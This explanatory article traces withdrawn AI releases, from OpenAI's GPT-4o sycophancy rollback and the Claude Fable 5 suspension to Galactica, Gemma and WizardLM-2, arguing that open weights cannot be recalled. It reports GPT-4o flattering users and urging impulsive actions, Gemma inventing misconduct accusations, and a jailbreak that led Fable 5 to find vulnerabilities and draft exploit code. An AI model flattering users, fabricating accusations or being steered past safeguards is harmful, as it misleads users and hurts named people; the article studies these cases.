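# Withdrawn AI model releases and why open weights cannot be recalled

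## What does it mean to withdraw an AI model?

A developer withdraws an AI model when it stops offering the model after release. Developers have done this because they skipped a safety check, because the model failed in public, or because someone was using it for abuse. The press usually reports that the company "pulled" the model, but the effect depends on who holds the model's files. If only the developer has them, the model can stop working for every user within a day or so. If users have already downloaded them, those users can keep running the model as before, and the withdrawal removes only a web page.

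### Weights and the people who hold them

Those files consist mostly of weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. The weights and a small amount of code to run them make up the working model.

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but copying their weights costs very little. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta published in 2024, has about 405 billion parameters. Its weights take up 810 gigabytes at the original two bytes per parameter, or 405 gigabytes at one byte, and either version fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running a model that large is harder than storing it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that even the one-byte version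 needs eight data-centre graphics processors, which cost at least $200,000. Smaller models need much less hardware, and a version of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 with eight billion parameters runs on a personal computer.

A developer chooses how much of a model to hand over at release. A hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, answers users' requests on servers, and its weights stay there. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to unrestricted releases of weights, training data and code. The important step for withdrawal is when the weights become downloadable. "Open source" is a stricter term that usually also requires the training code and a permissive licence. Meta's Llama models are open-weight but have neither.

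Many people use open-weight models through a hosted service because they lack the hardware or the patience to run one themselves. If that service closes, they lose access, just as ChatGPT users would if ChatGPT closed. But the model is still open-weight, since other people can download the same files and run them at home or on a rented machine.

Most open weights reach the public through a model hub, a website where developers publish weights and others download them. The best known is Hugging Face. Another is ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba set up. Each model on a hub has a repository, a folder of files with a page describing them. Someone who has downloaded the files can usually upload them again to their own repository. A copy with unaltered weights is called a mirror.

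Changing a model's weights produces a derivative. People do this by fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples), merging the weights of several models into one, or compressing the model. A common form of compression is quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Flaws carry over along with abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers who build open weights into their own systems inherit any flaws in those weights.

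### Five ways to "pull" a model

The mildest step is closing a demo, a web page where visitors can try a model. Whoever runs the page can shut it without asking anyone. Meta did this in November 2022 with Galactica, its language model for science. Shutting the page has no effect on weights already on a hub or on other people's disks.

A rollback returns the users of a service to an earlier version of the model. The operator must have kept that version and have the machines to run it. If other companies offer the model on their own platforms, the switch has to happen there too. Users don't need to do anything for the switch to happen, and they cannot refuse it.

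Deleting a repository, as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2 in April 2024, stops new downloads from that address. Either the developer or the hub can do this alone. To remove a mirror, the developer needs the cooperation of the person who uploaded it or the hub that stores it. Neither the developer nor the hub can delete a copy on a private disk.

A developer may instead publish corrected weights and ask people to use them from then on. This works only for those who download the new files and stop using the old ones. The operator of a hosted model can update it for everyone, but, as Bengio and colleagues observe, the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Solaiman and colleagues list this among the benefits of running a model locally, because the user keeps the same version and doesn't depend on anyone outside. That helps a laboratory trying to reproduce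 last year's results, but it also means a faulty version can stay in use for years after its developer has replaced it.

Recall is the most demanding of the five. It requires everyone who already holds a copy to return, delete or disable it, including those who took one in order to misuse it. A model developer often has little more than a download count, so it can't contact holders the way a carmaker can write to the registered owners of cars with a faulty brake.

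European legislators made a similar distinction between withdrawal and recall in Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers (the organisations that use it) have it. Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a failed recall is still a recall. The distinction hardly matters for a hosted model, because switching off the servers ends both the offer and the use. With open weights, a developer can complete the withdrawal in minutes and never make any progress on the recall.

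### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update came from a late stage of training in which the model writes answers, the company rates them by several reward signals, and highly rated answers become more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

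OpenAI's checks before launch had given mixed results. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the version early seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable results. It launched the version anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

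The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a service places ahead of each conversation, which left the weights unchanged. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day, Fortune reported. By late Tuesday OpenAI said that all users had the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

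*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first notice of the reversal, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. None of them had to download or agree to anything for the reversal to take effect. The faulty version was gone five days after the first users received it, but the reversal could not undo advice that people had already taken from it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fourteen months later a government order took a hosted model offline. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

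On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, explained that the directive covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both Fable and Mythos for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) identified the Commerce Department as the source of the order, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that a US official had confirmed it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

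The reason for the order is less well documented than the order itself, because most of what is public comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including its own and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It also said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Kahn reported that some observers suspected a political motive, because the administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since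 February over the military use of its models. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July, as MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) confirmed the same day. The public had used the model for three days before losing access for between 18 and 19 days. A set of US organisations regained Mythos 5 slightly earlier, after the government approved this on 26 June.

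When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it also added a newly trained classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what passes between user and model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The service sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The drawback is that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic can enforce this safeguard because every request to Fable 5 goes through servers it controls. Someone running the weights on their own machine could leave the classifier out.

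Anthropic protested against the order, objecting to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". "Recalling" was accurate under the European definition, because the company had disabled a system already in use. It did so on the evening the letter arrived, faster than any carmaker could recall its cars.

Customers used the model through Anthropic's own servers and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On 30 June, Anthropic still had to restore access on those three platforms. All three companies were known business partners, however, and no customer had the weights. If the weights had been stolen, Anthropic would no longer have controlled every copy. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights would carry much the same risks as published ones, although as of December 2025 they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case. OpenAI and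 Anthropic could both reverse a release for hundreds of millions of people because each still controlled every copy of its model in use. A developer gives up that control when it puts weights on a hub.

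## What did Meta take down when it withdrew Galactica?

Meta took down the Galactica demo in November 2022 but left the model available for anyone to download, and people were still downloading it in the summer of 2026.

About eight people built Galactica at Papers with Code, a group inside Meta that ran a popular index of machine-learning research. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) offered the model as a remedy for information overload. They argued that a search engine can point scientists to papers, but a language model trained on those papers might also connect them, summarise them and write reviews and encyclopedia articles about them.

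### Three days in November

The demo opened on 15 November 2022. That day Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that a user could type in some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022). Meta also advertised that the model could solve maths problems, write scientific code and annotate molecules and proteins, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023).

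Visitors soon posted text that read like science but was wrong. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) reported that people testing the model's limits got "realistic nonsense". VentureBeat described some of the output as highly offensive. Other users were playing with the model, and Ross Taylor, who led the project, remembered someone asking for a theorem on finding a girlfriend.

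The demo had a content filter, but it blocked legitimate scientific topics and still let some racist text through. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, requests for text on "racism" or "AIDS" returned only a message that the query had not passed the filter.

On 17 November Papers with Code announced that it had "paused the demo for now". It gave no reason and said its models were still "available for researchers who want to learn more about the work". *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) took this to mean that researchers would have to ask for the models, though the notice set no such condition. Twelve days later, Snoswell and Burgess wrote in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (2022) that Meta had disabled the demo but that anyone could still use the model's code.

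Most accounts give the demo's duration as three days, but *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, gives two. Both figures fit the dates, because the demo went up on a Tuesday and came down two days later, on Thursday, so it was online for at least part of three calendar days.

### What the model consisted of

Meta trained Galactica on a dataset of 106 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. News reports usually mention the 48 million papers, which supplied 83% of the tokens. Code, reference works, scientific databases and smaller sources bring the total to about 62 million documents. Most language models of the time were trained on text scraped from the web with little selection. Taylor and colleagues chose their sources and made a little over four training passes through them, partly to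 find out whether a smaller, cleaner collection would be enough.

Meta released five Galactica models, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. It limited the size of the largest so that other researchers could run it on a single server of Nvidia A100 processors. At two bytes per parameter, that model's weights come to about 240 gigabytes. An outsider with one such server could therefore run the same model that Meta had used in its demo.

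The designers put particular effort into citations. In the training text, they marked where each reference began and ended and put the cited paper's title between the marks. The trained model could then fill in a title where a reference belonged. LeCun promised this feature in his tweet, and the paper includes a direct test of it.

The largest Galactica model named the right paper for 51.9% of 644 machine-learning concepts and 69.1% of 110 concepts from other fields. In the task closest to real writing, it named the right paper for 36.6% of 1,869 passages from papers, each cut off just before a citation. The best of three search systems scored 30.9%, 17.3% and 8.2% on the same tasks. Unlike a search system, which can only return papers in its index, a language model can also produce a plausible title for a paper that nobody wrote.

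Visitors to the demo may have seen worse results than these. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor later told the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the team had raised the demo's temperature to 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word, and the higher setting improved the prose but made the citations less accurate.

### What the developers had tested

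Taylor and colleagues also tested the model for bias, toxicity and truthfulness before release and published the results. They compared it mainly with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and with OPT, an earlier general-purpose model from Meta.

| Test | Ideal score | Galactica 120B | GPT-3 | OPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 50 | 60.5 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| StereoSet (stereotypes and language skill) | 100 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
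| TruthfulQA (correct answers) | 100% | 26% | not reported | 21% |

CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so a model with no preference would score 50. Galactica came closer to 50 overall than the other two models, but it scored 77.4 on sexual orientation and did worse than both on age. StereoSet also includes unrelated sentences as options, so that a model doesn't look unbiased just because it is bad at language.

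To test for toxicity, the team had Galactica continue each of 5,000 opening phrases 25 times, generating 20 tokens each time. An automatic classifier then rated how abusive each continuation was. Galactica's toxicity rates were substantially lower than those of the other models.

The truthfulness result was much weaker. Galactica chose the right answer to about one in four of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which cover subjects such as health, law and finance. It still did better than OPT and another open model, BLOOM, which got 19%. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that performance was low in absolute terms and wrote that developers would need a way to verify a model's output before using it in production.

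The team did some safety testing, but the tests had little in common with the demo. Twenty tokens make roughly a sentence, and the demo wrote whole articles. A classifier that looks for abuse in a sentence could easily miss an article that argues for a racist conclusion in polite academic prose. Galactica did not score well on the multiple-choice questions, and even a good score would not have guaranteed that a page of free text was accurate. The team also judged the model mainly by whether it beat other models, which it could do while still being wrong most of the time, and the paper sets no minimum score for release.

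A year later, Taylor was blunter, saying that the team was overstretched and had "lost situational awareness at launch by releasing demo of a base model without checks". The software developer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced his remarks on his blog. A base model has been through its main training but not the later tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Taken with the paper, Taylor's admission suggests that the developers tested the model but released the public demo without checking it separately.

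### Who was to blame?

Critics objected to Meta's claims as well as to the output. In *Galactica*, an essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, a writer who had tried the demo called LeCun's description of it "simply false" and argued that a model with good benchmark results had failed in real use. The citation figures in Meta's own paper support the first charge, because a model that picks the right reference for little more than a third of passages cannot be relied on to write a paper with relevant references. Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that big technology companies would keep releasing such systems because they could and because they feared someone else would do it first.

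After Meta took down the demo, an unrepentant LeCun tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also linked approvingly to a comment that blamed Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, for the loss of a useful demo. *bigshot chief scientist of major corporation cant handle criticism* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, replied that Meta, not Marcus, had decided to remove it. The post is plainly right, because Marcus had no access to Meta's servers and a company that publishes a demo can expect criticism.

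Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, gave VentureBeat a calmer defence a year later. She said that Galactica was a research project with a low-key release, and that Meta took the demo down so that people would not be misled into using it. She regretted that it had come without a guide to responsible use. She thought the public had suddenly expected a product that would write their papers, which she said Meta had never intended. But LeCun had told the public on the first day that Galactica would generate a paper, so Meta had done much to create that expectation.

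Taylor's account is more critical of the team and less critical of the model. He said the demo had carried four disclaimers about hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented things as fact. The team had wanted to show the model "warts and all" and to collect real scientific questions for later training. Instead, the demo let journalists query the model outside its intended field, and he conceded that "we should have known better". He told Lambert that the group had wanted to be first and had probably taken far too much risk, which fits Shah's account of the industry.

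Taylor still considers the criticism overblown, and Lambert agrees. Taylor doubts that a better model would have helped, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election. ChatGPT's success offers some support for this. OpenAI released it two weeks after Galactica, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months even though it also invented facts. The comparison is limited, though, because OpenAI launched a general chatbot and acknowledged this weakness in its announcement, while Meta had promised scientific papers with references, where an invented source does more damage.

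The full reason for the removal may not be public. Computing stated that Meta turned Galactica off because it was producing false information, and Pineau gave a similar explanation. But Taylor, who led the project, told Lambert that there was another story behind the removal, that the true reasons would astonish people, and that he wasn't sure he could discuss them.

When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, it required researchers to fill in a form to get the weights. Asked why, LeCun said that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". A week after the release, someone posted a download link for the weights on the message board 4chan.

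### Galactica's weights since 2022

Meta never restricted Galactica's weights in the same way. A copy of the Hugging Face page for the largest model, Meta AI's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, dated 28 July 2026, shows the weights still available more than three and a half years after the demo closed. They were listed under Meta's old company name, Facebook, and had 701 downloads in the previous month. That is a small number for a model hub, and a download doesn't prove that anyone ran the model. The page also covers only one of the five sizes.

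The page gives ready-made commands for running the model, including in a compressed form that needs less memory. It warns that Galactica often hallucinates, and it advises against using the model in production without safeguards. The licence forbids commercial use. The page does not mention that Meta closed the public demo two days after opening it.

There are other ways to get the models. In July 2026, the public index of Python software still listed Papers with Code's *galai*, a package that loads any of the five models with a couple of lines of code. Microsoft's cloud catalogue offers the smallest model through Microsoft Azure's *facebook-galactica-125m*, an entry last updated in May 2023. Another Hugging Face user has uploaded a copy of that model with Meta's original description, Meta AI's *galactica 125m* (2022). Lambert said in his interview with Taylor that people could run the models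 and build their own demos.

Meta closed the Galactica demo but never stopped offering the model, so strictly speaking it did not withdraw Galactica. Closing a demo is the mildest way to "pull" a model. It dealt with part of the problem, because a casual visitor could no longer get a fake paper in a few seconds and Meta was no longer serving the text itself. But someone who wanted to produce false papers in bulk could still use the downloaded weights, without the demo's content filter or disclaimers.

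### Google removes Gemma from AI Studio

Google took a similar step three years later with Gemma, its open model. On 31 October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, complaining that Gemma had made up accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Hours later Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out and building with its models. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, wrote that Google was vague about its reasons but that the letter appeared to be the cause.

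The dispute had begun at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, where Blackburn questioned a Google representative about news articles that Gemma had invented. The articles linked her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to false allegations of child abuse. She later found that the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" also produced links to fake news stories, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). Invented references had already embarrassed Meta, but Gemma's supported a false accusation against a named person.

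Google's defence resembled Pineau's. The company said it had not meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). In its reply to Senator Marsha Blackburn, it argued that all large language models hallucinate and that taking Gemma out of AI Studio had reduced the risk enough. Blackburn rejected both arguments. She had already called the hallucinations "dangerous and deeply concerning" in a statement of 3 November, quoted in her office's *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025).

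She had a point on the second argument. Android Authority reported that developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. If Google changed nothing else, an application using the API could have given its users the same false answer. API access doesn't show whether Google also kept the weights up for download after 31 October, which is less well documented than the removal from AI Studio. Either way, Google could filter what its API returned about the senator, but not what Gemma wrote on developers' own machines.

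## Why did Microsoft pull WizardLM-2, and what became of it?

Microsoft pulled WizardLM-2 in April 2024. The researchers who made it said this was because they had skipped a toxicity test that the company required. Unlike Meta, which had closed Galactica's demo but left the weights up, Microsoft took down the weights within hours. By then other people had copied them, and in July 2026 one of those copies was still getting almost ten thousand downloads a month.

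### Two days in April

WizardLM was a group of researchers in China who worked for Microsoft Research Asia. They specialised in fine-tuning other developers' models to follow instructions better. On Monday 15 April 2024, the group announced three models in a blog post, *WizardLM 2* (WizardLM, 2024). The largest, WizardLM-2 8x22B, was based on Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral. It has 141 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The other two models had 70 billion and 7 billion parameters.

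The announcement focused on performance. The group had people compare answers from WizardLM-2 and its rivals without knowing which model wrote which, and reported that the largest WizardLM-2 model came only slightly behind a version of GPT-4. It also used MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. The post gave no results for toxicity, bias or any other safety measure, although Galactica's developers had published some for their model.

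WizardLM uploaded two of the three models, the 8x22B and the 7B. The group wrote on *WizardLM*, its Hugging Face activity page, that the 70B model and demos would follow "in the coming days". The two uploaded models carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the work and is irrevocable by its own terms. The 70B model was due to carry Meta's Llama 2 licence, which suggests the group had built it on Llama 2.

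Microsoft seems never to have uploaded the 70B model. Users were still hoping for it after the deletion, and the model library of Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, lists only the 7B and 8x22B sizes. The withdrawal kept only the 70B model from the public, because nobody outside Microsoft had a copy of it yet.

The deletion came to light when a user asked the group about weights that had disappeared about 20 minutes earlier. WizardLM apologised, saying that it had not released a model in months, did not know the new release process, and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which measures how often a model produces abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful text. All new models now had to complete this test, it said, and it was finishing the test quickly and would re-release the model as soon as possible. It posted the same apology on Twitter on 16 April, and Android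 Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduced the tweet.

Accounts differ on how long the weights were up. The technology news site The Information said in a report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers Without Adequate Safety* (2024), that they were released on Tuesday and removed a few hours later. The group's blog post gives the release date as Monday. The time difference between Beijing and the United States may explain the discrepancy, but either way the weights were public for little more than a day at most.

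The removal went well beyond WizardLM-2. On 16 April, Hugging Face told users that the author had made all of WizardLM's models and datasets private, both in the group's own account and in Microsoft's. People had been downloading those models more than 100,000 times a month, and some demos that relied on them would now fail. Hugging Face apologised and said it was trying to reach the author and Microsoft.

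A missed test on a new model does not explain why the older ones were also removed. Perhaps someone at Microsoft wanted to check whether they had skipped the process too, but that is a guess. Microsoft declined to comment when 404 Media asked about the deletion for its article *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The public explanation therefore rests on the group's apology and the account of one unnamed employee who spoke to The Information.

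### The check that the team missed

That employee said the Deployment Safety Board had to approve any AI model before anyone at Microsoft could publish it. According to the excerpt on Slashdot, the board tested whether a model could carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

Six months earlier, *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, had described a narrower board. It was a joint body with OpenAI that reviewed frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before release, and GPT-4 had gone through one. For each review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the product built on the model.

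A fine-tuned version of a public Mistral model would hardly have counted as a frontier model in that sense. Microsoft may have expanded the board's responsibilities by then, which would fit the group's remark about a "new release process". Or the employee may have used the board's name loosely for a broader review. The apology mentions toxicity testing but not the board, so it doesn't settle the matter. It also doesn't make clear whether the missing approval required only toxicity testing or other checks as well.

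Neither Microsoft nor the group has explained how the weights were released without approval. WizardLM's post linked to a collection in Microsoft's Hugging Face account, so somebody with the right to publish there did so before the test had taken place. The check was probably a rule for staff to follow that the upload process didn't enforce, so anyone with access to the account could make a model public whether or not the board had seen it. The group's excuse that it forgot the step supports this, since an enforced check would have blocked the release.

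Other people at Microsoft did follow a release process for open models. In the same month, the company released Phi-3, a family of small open-weight models. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the Phi-3 team worked with the company's AI Red Team, specialists who try to make models misbehave. They probed Phi-3 for help with phishing, hate speech, sexual content and violence, trained it further on examples aimed at the weaknesses they found, and then tested it again. By Microsoft's own figures, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content after several rounds. Testing before release is useful because developers can still change the model while they hold the only copy.

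Microsoft also changed its review system in 2024, when staff submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance. It introduced an internal tool that gathers the company's requirements into one workflow, and in mid-September it added a dashboard to track whether teams had completed them. A manager using the dashboard might well notice a missing toxicity test, but the tool would stop a premature upload only if teams could not publish until they had completed the requirements. Microsoft's description of the tool includes no such restriction.

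### Where the copies went

On 16 April, the day of the apology, a Hugging Face user called alpindale uploaded a mirror of the largest model under the name *WizardLM-2-8x22B*. 404 Media reported that others did the same on Hugging Face and GitHub. According to Android Authority, a link to a GitHub page listing several mirrors was circulating on WizardLM's own Discord channel.

At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights come to about 280 gigabytes, too much for many home connections to download in a few hours. In *winner winner chicken dinner*, a Hugging Face discussion thread attached to the mirror, one user said they had downloaded the model before it disappeared but expected to need two more days to fetch others. Most people who wanted WizardLM-2 probably missed the original release, but they could still get the model once one person had finished the download and put the files back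 up.

The deletion also drew attention to the model. OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, described a surge of interest, with Reddit users clamouring for a model they presumed to be toxic.

Users soon made the model easier to run. In the same Hugging Face thread, people described using versions compressed to about two and four bits per parameter, and one had uploaded a data file that helps others compress the model with less damage. Another user published a collection of 13 items, and Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B exl2 7.0bpw* lists each version's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts a sample text, where lower is better. Going from seven bits to four shrinks the weights from roughly 123 to 70 gigabytes and raises perplexity only from 4.59 to 4.94, so users could save a lot of memory before the model got much worse. At 2.25 bits, perplexity jumps to 7.78.

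Ollama's *wizardlm2:8x22b-q2_K*, a version of the largest model, takes up 52 gigabytes. The 7B model, compressed to 4.1 gigabytes, fits on an ordinary laptop.

Companies also sold access to the model, which the Apache licence allows. In May 2026, Novita's *Wizardlm 2 8x22B* offered it at $0.62 per million tokens. That page and DeepInfra's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* both advertised it as "Microsoft AI's most advanced Wizard model", so a customer could easily have taken it for a current Microsoft release. Featherless' *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024) listed the model under alpindale's name, which made the source of its copy clearer.

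The most recent figures show modest but real use. Alpindale's mirror, an unauthorised copy of the deleted model, had 9,808 downloads in the month before 26 July 2026. Mistral's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model, which Mistral still offered, had 24,702 in a month, according to a September 2026 copy of the page *Model Card for Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.1* by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues. The mirror was therefore getting about two-fifths as many downloads. These counts don't show how many people use either model, because one automated system can download the same files many times.

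Ollama's *wizardlm2:7b-q5_1* recorded 308,300 downloads of the WizardLM-2 family on Ollama in January 2025, and the total had risen to 615,400 in April 2026. About half of the downloads came more than eight months after Microsoft withdrew the model.

Paid access has since dwindled. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes users' requests to whichever company runs the model they want. In February 2026 its users sent WizardLM-2 8x22B about 26 million tokens a day and got nearly 3 million back, according to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024). By May the model ranked 240th for the week, and no provider on OpenRouter has served it since 18 November 2026, according to a later copy of the page. The most likely reason is age, since a model from early 2024 has many better competitors.

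### OctoAI's toxicity test

OctoAI began offering WizardLM-2 8x22B almost as soon as it came out and kept offering it after Microsoft withdrew it. That same week, OctoAI published its own toxicity test of the model. It was selling access to the model, so it had a commercial interest in a good result. Its partner in the test, Vijil, sells evaluations of AI systems and stood to gain from the publicity.

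Vijil gave 9,900 prompts to each of three models. Some came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings that tend to draw abusive continuations. A custom adversarial model generated others, and human testers wrote the rest. For each category, Vijil chose the prompts that their authors considered most provocative. The pass rate is the percentage of responses that an automatic classifier did not flag as toxic.

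OctoAI compared WizardLM-2 with the base version of Mixtral 8x22B and with Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older, smaller model tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the pass rates, starting with the category where WizardLM-2 improved most on the base version.

| Category | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x22B base | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 96.5% | 75.6% | 95.4% | 1,000 |
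| Severe toxicity | 97.4% | 79.8% | 96.8% | 1,000 |
| Profanity | 96.4% | 79.6% | 96.4% | 1,000 |
| Identity attacks | 100% | 86.8% | 99.0% | 1,000 |
| Flirtation | 99.4% | 93.0% | 99.3% | 1,000 |
| Sexually explicit | 99.3% | 93.7% | 99.5% | 1,000 |
| Threat | 100% | 96.6% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Continuation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2,850 |
| Adversarial attacks | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 50 |

OctoAI gave WizardLM-2 an overall score of 98.33, against 89.46 for the base model and 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The first two scores are plain averages of the nine categories, but the same calculation gives Mixtral 8x7B Instruct 98.49, slightly more than WizardLM-2. OctoAI did not explain the lower figure, which looks like a mistake. That figure made WizardLM-2 appear clearly cleaner than an established instruction-tuned model, although their category results are about the same.

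The gap between WizardLM-2 and its base model is reliable. The pass rates work out to about 112 toxic answers from WizardLM-2 and 949 from the base model. Such a gap is not surprising, since a base model mostly continues whatever text it receives and so tends to follow abusive text with more abuse. WizardLM-2 did worse than both of the others on adversarial attacks, but with only 50 prompts, the difference is only two answers.

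WizardLM had not described any training aimed at safety. In its published method, AI models rewrote instructions into harder and more varied ones, and then several leading models, some of them proprietary, taught and graded one another. The last stage of training rewarded WizardLM-2 for the quality of instructions and the correctness of its reasoning, but the published outline mentions no reward for avoiding harm. WizardLM-2 may have scored well because it learned politeness from models whose developers had trained them to be polite. If so, the group got a fairly clean model partly by luck, and could not have known this without testing it.

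### Did Microsoft ever finish its own test?

The group had promised a toxicity test and a re-release, but seems to have published neither. About three months after the apology, WizardLM announced a paper on Auto Evol-Instruct, an automated version of its method for generating training instructions. In the announcement, the group discussed the data behind WizardLM-2, so it had not disowned the model, but it gave no toxicity results or new link to the weights.

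Some of the older models reappeared on Hugging Face under a new account, *WizardLM Team*. One of them, WizardLM 13B V1.2, which WizardLM (2023) had released, was public there in August 2026. The group's original account had no public models in June 2026, as its WizardLM page shows, but the group is still active on Hugging Face.

The mirror's description, which alpindale copied from Microsoft's page, still lists the WizardLM-2 paper as "Upcoming". Hugging Face has scored the mirror for its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, using six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, none of which measures toxicity.

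Microsoft may have run the test privately. If the model had passed, the company would have had little reason to hold back the re-release its researchers had promised. A failure would explain the silence, but Microsoft may also have wanted to avoid reviving the embarrassment, or seen no point in releasing a model people already had. The public record does not strongly favour any of these explanations. OctoAI's result doesn't settle the question either, because Microsoft never published its test questions or the passing score.

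### What could the missing test have changed?

On 10 April, five days before WizardLM's announcement, Willison noted in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b* that Mistral had released the base model, Mixtral 8x22B. It was a 281-gigabyte download shared by torrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. Anyone who wanted a large model to produce abuse could already use Mixtral 8x22B, which by OctoAI's figures gave toxic answers more than eight times as often as WizardLM-2. Measured by toxicity alone, WizardLM-2's marginal risk, meaning the risk it added beyond that of existing models, was close to zero.

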